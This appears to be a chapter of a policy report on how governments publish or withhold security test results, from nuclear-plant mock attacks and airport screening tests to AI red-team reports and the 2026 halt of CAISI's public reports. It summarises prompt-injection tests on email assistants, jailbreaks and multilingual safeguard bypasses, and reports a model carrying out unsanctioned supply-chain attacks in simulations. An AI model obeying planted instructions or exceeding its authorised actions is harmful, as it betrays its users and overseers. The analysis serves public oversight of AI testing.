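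Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, companies no longer have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, at least where they normally keep the information private and the government has promised to do the same. The exemption fits a design document that the email company gave to its testers. It fits the testers' own result less well because the government produced it, although officials could withhold any part that revealed the design document's contents.

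NNSA removed passages from the public version of its *SNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers the contractor that runs Sandia National Laboratories. It cited Exemption 4 and a separate exemption for law-enforcement records that could endanger someone's safety. The remaining text near the start praises the contractor's "proactive leadership". Readers can see which exemption NNSA used for each gap, but they can't tell whether the missing words were praise or criticism.

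### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had to decide how much to publish about failed defences. Since 2005 the law has required it to test the guards at each American nuclear power plant at least once every three years. Mock attackers with laser equipment try to reach and "destroy" enough of the plant's safety equipment to damage the reactor. The plant knows the date in advance, partly so that nobody mistakes the exercise for a real attack.

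If the attackers expose a serious weakness, the NRC expects the plant to correct it or add protection before the inspectors leave. The plant's managers receive a detailed report, which is safeguards information. The public gets a short cover letter saying whether the inspectors found a problem. The NRC grades problems by colour, with green the least serious, but for anything worse it reveals only that the finding was "greater than green".

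Each year the NRC also sends Congress a classified and a public report on the tests. The public report gives combined results without showing how the attackers got in or which plants they beat. People who live near a plant can therefore find out how the industry performed and whether inspectors found a problem there, but not whether its guards failed to stop the attackers.

As with the Bank of England's pooled reports, the public has to trust the regulator to follow up, but the NRC can order repairs and shut a plant down. Congress can also compare the public report with the classified one.

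### Sixty-seven failures in seventy airport tests

Citing leaked secret results, ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

The department reassigned TSA's acting head the same day. The homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, said he had ordered changes when he first heard the results, before ABC's report, so the leak may not have prompted the reforms that followed. The leak let the public judge how serious the problem was, but officials still could not discuss the figure freely, because under Executive Order 13526 a leak doesn't declassify information.

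John Roth, the department's inspector general, told Congress that autumn that his auditors had run multiple tests at eight airports and that the results were "disappointing and troubling". He blamed the equipment, the procedures and human error, and said that the testers had no special training in terrorist methods. He withheld the number of failures, the names of the airports and the details of the methods. His testimony was more useful to the public than a statement that TSA had "room for improvement", and probably of little use to a smuggler.

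Earlier that year Roth had a separate dispute with TSA over an audit of computer security at New York's John F. Kennedy airport. TSA marked several passages as sensitive security information. Roth thought they were safe to publish, partly because similar information had appeared in earlier public reports. He appealed to TSA's head, but the office that had made the redactions replied instead and upheld them. Roth published the redacted report and wrote in an accompanying letter that he feared officials had used the label to conceal negative information.

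As inspector general, Roth could read the unredacted text and had no reason to protect TSA, but he couldn't overrule its redactions. By objecting publicly, he at least let readers know that someone who had seen the missing passages doubted the reason for removing them.

### Redaction rules for AI developers

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a report when they release a new one. The largest developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, and publish a summary if this is necessary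 to assess or reduce the risks.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer may remove from the public version | Material it must withhold to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Material that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation of the redactions | Must describe their character and justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | No equivalent duty to the public |
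| Who has the full version | The developer, which must keep it for five years | The AI Office, except for anything that national security law requires the developer to remove |

Under both California's and the EU's rules, the developer makes the first decision about what to redact. California's rules give readers more information about each redaction. The EU's are better for catching a company that has hidden a serious finding, because a regulator gets the unredacted text and can compare it with the published version. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules for these models. But the public may never learn that the AI Office disagreed with a redaction.

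The trade secret exception in California's SB 53 could be broad. A company might argue that a list of failed attacks shows how its safeguards work, or that rivals could learn from its mistakes. But the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that removed every serious failure from its published findings and then described its tests as reassuring could still break the law.

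If an American agency classified part of its findings about a weakness in a model, the developer would probably have to remove that part from its report to the AI Office. European officials could then know less about the weakness than the developer's cleared American staff.

### What Britain's institute publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department but cannot force companies to submit their models. In a 2024 account of its approach, it said it would publish selected results and hold back proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. It keeps details of its methods confidential because a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to pass it.

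The institute has published its findings in several formats. In May 2024 it reported that all the models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but identified the five models in its report only by colour. Later that year it published results for named models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, jointly with its American counterpart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 mostly combined results from many models. The named reports help customers choose between products, while combining results makes it easier to describe dangerous abilities without showing attackers which model is weakest.

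Government testers can see far more than they publish. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving British and American testers versions of its models without safeguards, along with documented vulnerabilities and its classifiers' scores. The company might well refuse to share this material if the testers were likely to publish it.

Under British freedom-of-information law, officials who withhold a record to protect national security or commercial interests normally have to consider whether the public interest in releasing it outweighs the public interest in withholding it. This test doesn't apply to information from or about the intelligence agencies, which has an absolute exemption. The American exemptions for classified and commercial information have no public-interest test.

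### Protecting the attack without hiding the failure

The strongest reason for secrecy is that attackers can use a good finding as instructions. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, warns that details of how someone jailbroke a model could give adversaries a blueprint. This risk is greatest when a weakness can't be fully fixed, as is common in AI. Even a failure rate can help an attacker. Someone who would have given up because he believed screeners would catch him nine times in ten may go ahead after reading that they missed 67 weapons in 70. Secrecy can also make hosts more candid, since they have less bad publicity to fear.

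The opposing argument is that officials have much more to lose by revealing too much than by withholding too much. An official who releases a dangerous detail may lose her job, but few people will ever notice if she blacks out a harmless passage. On paper, Executive Order 13526 treats both as violations and allows penalties for either. It also encourages people with authorised access to challenge improper secrecy and promises to protect them from retaliation. But challenges take time. ISOO reported in August 2026 that the final appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting, more than half of them because agencies had missed their own deadlines. Most people who could recognise an abuse also depend on their clearance for their careers.

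Congress tried to discourage unnecessary secrecy with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* discusses. Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, still considers overclassification rampant. She proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and rewards for staff who successfully challenge a classification decision. Neither would help much with a finding that only a few people have seen, unless one of them is willing to object.

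In most cases, officials could publish the outcome of a test without revealing the attack. For the Air Force's email assistant, they could withhold the hidden text and the name of the base but publish the test date, the severity of the result and whether the repair had passed a retest. If even that would help an attacker, they could set a date after the repair to publish it. Nuclear weapon designs are an exception, because repairing one AI model doesn't make the information any less dangerous.

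Someone with access to the full report should also be able to tell Congress if the public version is misleading, but this may become harder for contractors. In November 2026, Trump signed an order that made the White House a gatekeeper between federal contractors and Congress (Wakeman, 2026, *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress*). Agencies can suspend companies that don't comply or bar them from government work, which gives contractors that know about a hidden failure another reason not to report it.

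## The US government's halt to public AI test reports in 2026

Officials can keep a report from the public without classifying it by leaving it unpublished, and they rarely have to explain why unless someone requests it. US officials have reportedly done this twice with AI testing, first with one exercise in 2024 and then, from June 2026, with all the public reports of CAISI, which tests AI for the Commerce Department.

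### An exercise with 139 findings

In October 2024 a red team attacked four companies' AI systems at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The non-profit Humane Intelligence organised the exercise with a government partner and chose the red team from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online round that 457 people joined.

According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the exercise was part of a programme run by NIST, CAISI's parent body, and the testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's language model Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The testers also tried using NIST's list of risks from generative AI, and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use.

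The organisers wrote a report, but nobody published it. One participant, writing in *unofficial publication* (2025), noted that this was in January 2025 and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions". According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was held back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected opposition to work on diversity. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

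No public document confirms the political explanation. A former NIST employee told WIRED that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too, so some of the caution probably predated the election. In November 2025, NIST also published a report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues on a related pilot, so it did not suppress the whole programme. But that pilot tested whether AI applications would reveal television plots or give bad advice on meals and travel, topics less likely to cause embarrassment than advice on joining terrorist groups.

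Company representatives attended the conference exercise, so the four hosts could learn about their own weaknesses. Other developers, whose models might have failed in the same languages, had no report to learn from. A year later, the organisers' account of the exercise, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, still referred only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

### What CAISI published before June 2026

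CAISI's most prominent reports concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on performance, cost and security. In one test, it planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read, like the hidden text in the email example. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents built on the leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

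A business choosing a model could use these results because CAISI had tried the same attacks on competing products. But the results also favoured American companies, and CAISI needed no permission from DeepSeek to run the tests.

Even before the halt, CAISI published selectively. It was less open about the models that American developers gave it before release. NIST, its parent agency, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST did describe on its website a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models.

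### What the June order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations and for setting the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order doesn't define the threshold. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public.

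The other was a voluntary framework for developers. They could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and help choose those partners. Public release could come later. The section states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

The order directs officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It doesn't define that phrase, and it neither mentions sharing with the public nor forbids publication. It allows nondisclosure requirements when developers provide early access to a model, which could limit what officials publish about it.

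Section 3 doesn't mention CAISI, although it requires the three agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. Its classified process covers only cyber capabilities, while CAISI's DeepSeek reports also covered matters such as cost and general performance. The order alone therefore can't explain a halt to all of CAISI's public reports.

### An instruction from the White House

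On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The instruction reportedly followed growing concern that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

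The *Journal* also described a disagreement over who should do the testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. This dispute and security concerns could both have led to the halt, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI.

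Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The government may apply it that way, but the text is less clear. It lets the director decide which models are covered, but doesn't specify who decides what sharing is appropriate.

If the pause was meant to last only while officials implemented the order, there was less reason for it after 1 August, when the White House said it had finished the framework. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI had still not resumed publishing.

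### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House would not disclose what its AI framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). AI companies had more influence over the framework than the public did. The national cyber director's office reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits (Data Privacy and Security Insider).

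Hosts normally help to write the rules of engagement for a test, so this isn't suspicious in itself. But outsiders need to know the rules to interpret the results. They can't tell, for example, whether the government tests a model with its safeguards switched on. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose access too.

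Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but almost everything of substance was blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

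On 30 October the national cyber director's office refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government gave its reasons in a list of the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes.

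| Records withheld | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

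Some of these grounds are easier to accept than others. The names of the trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists, and publishing the names would show attackers who has early access to a powerful model. The draft order reportedly includes discussion with government lawyers, which agencies can often withhold.

The framework is harder to assess. Its seven pages could include a sensitive threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities, but they probably also include ordinary procedures, such as how a company applies. The government says it can't separate any part for release. A judge could check this by reading the document privately, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

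Even if Protect Democracy wins, the public may learn only how the government tests models, because none of the 30 records is described as a test result.

### Testers who report to the White House

By October the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

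The Associated Press gave a similar account in November, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

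The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

Reporting to a senior official can protect a red team, as it did in the Navy's submarine programme, where that official did not manage the submarines. The White House is less detached from the companies that CAISSI tests. It wants the United States to lead in AI, and bad results for American models could make that harder. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had changed a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a change while the centre publishes nothing.

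### The case for withholding

The administration has not published a detailed defence of the halt. The concerns attributed to it suggest an argument with four premises: that CAISSI's reports contain information attackers or foreign states could use, that this information is hard for them to get elsewhere, that removing the dangerous passages wouldn't be enough, and that the danger outweighs the benefits of publishing.

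It is plausible that public test reports contain information useful to adversaries. If a report showed that one model was much better than its rivals at breaking into computers, criminals could learn which model to use and foreign spies could learn which one to steal.

Attackers could learn the same things elsewhere more easily for some models than for others. Anyone can download a DeepSeek model and test it for as long as they like. Criminals can also experiment with a commercial chatbot, although the company may suspend their accounts. They can't test a model that only its developer, the government and a few partners have access to. Secrecy therefore protects most during early access and less once the model is on sale.

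The weakest premise in the case for the halt is that officials must withhold whole reports. A score on the classified benchmark might reveal what the NSA considers dangerous, but a comparison of prices would not. UK AISI still publishes findings about named American models. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Customers can learn from this that the problem has worsened without learning how to cause it. During the halt, the congressional auditor GAO also published its covert test of four chatbots.

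Developers take part voluntarily, and secrecy may also persuade them to give testers more access, especially to models without safeguards. But OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the week before the reported halt, when the centre was still publishing, so occasional public reports had evidently not deterred the company.

### What buyers, researchers and Congress lose

The argument for publishing also depends on several premises, mainly that people outside the executive branch need comparisons between models, that CAISI can provide something other testers can't, and that people would use what it publishes.

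To compare AI products, buyers need results from the same tests. Suppose two companies sell email assistants, and one reports that its assistant leaked private mail in 2 per cent of tests while the other reports 10 per cent. The second company may have used much better attacks, so a buyer cannot tell from these figures which assistant is safer. A tester that tried the same 50 attacks on both would give the buyer a fairer comparison. The US government already does something similar for cars by crashing them in standard tests and publishing the results.

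Researchers can no longer check CAISSI's methods. They would need to know what it did to find mistakes such as using attacks that were too easy or setting up a rival's model badly. Congress can still ask for secret briefings, but members can't show classified results to experts who lack clearance, or use them freely in public debate about new laws.

CAISI could be replaced, since UK AISI and METR also test leading models. But it can work with other American agencies and use their classified knowledge. Its results are also credible because it doesn't sell AI, although its closeness to the White House may make them less so.

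The premise that people would use the reports has less support. Budd wrote that they help businesses avoid unsafe models, but gave no figures on how many had done so. CAISI's reports also focused mainly on Chinese models, so they were of limited help to someone choosing between American ones. The public has therefore lost a partial check that might have improved.

The halt also affects developers with good results. When CAISI published reports, a favourable one could help a careful company stand out. Now that it publishes none, customers can't infer anything from the absence of a report on a particular company. If an assessment is classified, the developer can't publish it either.

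### Alternatives to a complete halt

Sensitive details can justify withholding part of a report, and occasionally all of it, but not withholding every report regardless of its contents. Suppose CAISI finds that the email assistant follows hidden instructions and forwards private mail in 14 of 50 attempts. It could limit the danger of publishing this result in several ways.

Publication could wait until the company's fix passes a retest or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first. Like other disclosure deadlines, this one works better for weaknesses the company can fix than for dangerous abilities, such as skill at writing malicious software, which may remain after the deadline. The delay also makes the report less useful. If the company replaces its model every six months and the 90 days begin on the day of release, customers would lack the results for about half the time the model is on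 sale.

A summary that left out the hidden text could appear on the day of release instead. Officials who want to please the company could soften it, but agreeing on its contents before the test would help prevent this. If every summary had to include the failure rate and what the testers had not examined, officials could not replace a failure rate of 14 in 50 with "occasional".

CAISSI could also write two versions of each report, as the nuclear regulator does for its mock attacks, with a full one for the company and cleared members of Congress, and a shorter one for the public. Members who read both could object if the public version was misleading, even if they couldn't explain exactly why. This protects more detail than a delay does, but it depends on members having the time and expertise to compare the two.

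The best arrangement would probably combine these methods, with a short public summary at release, a full version for Congress and a more detailed public report later. If a finding were so dangerous that even a summary would help attackers, CAISSI could instead announce that it had tested the model and was withholding the result. Attackers might infer from this that it had found something serious, so officials might occasionally have to delay the announcement too.

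A fixed publication date would matter as much as the format. The handling of the 2024 report shows that officials can withhold a finished document without announcing a decision. If they had to publish by a deadline or give Congress a written reason, they would find it harder to present a political delay as caution.

### Why developers' own reports are not a substitute

The public can still read what AI companies disclose, including the reports that California's SB 53 requires and Anthropic's accounts of break-ins by its models. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press noted that his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

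Developers' own reports can contain information that no government tester has, because developers know how they trained their models and can search their internal records. But each developer has a commercial interest in the result, chooses most of its own tests, and decides how hard to try to break its product. Even if every company is honest, their figures may not be comparable.

Readers also can't tell when the government's results differ from a company's. If the email company reported one leak in 50 attempts and CAISSI found 14, CAISSI could have published its own figure before the halt. During the halt, it can share that figure with the company and other officials, but customers will see only the company's.
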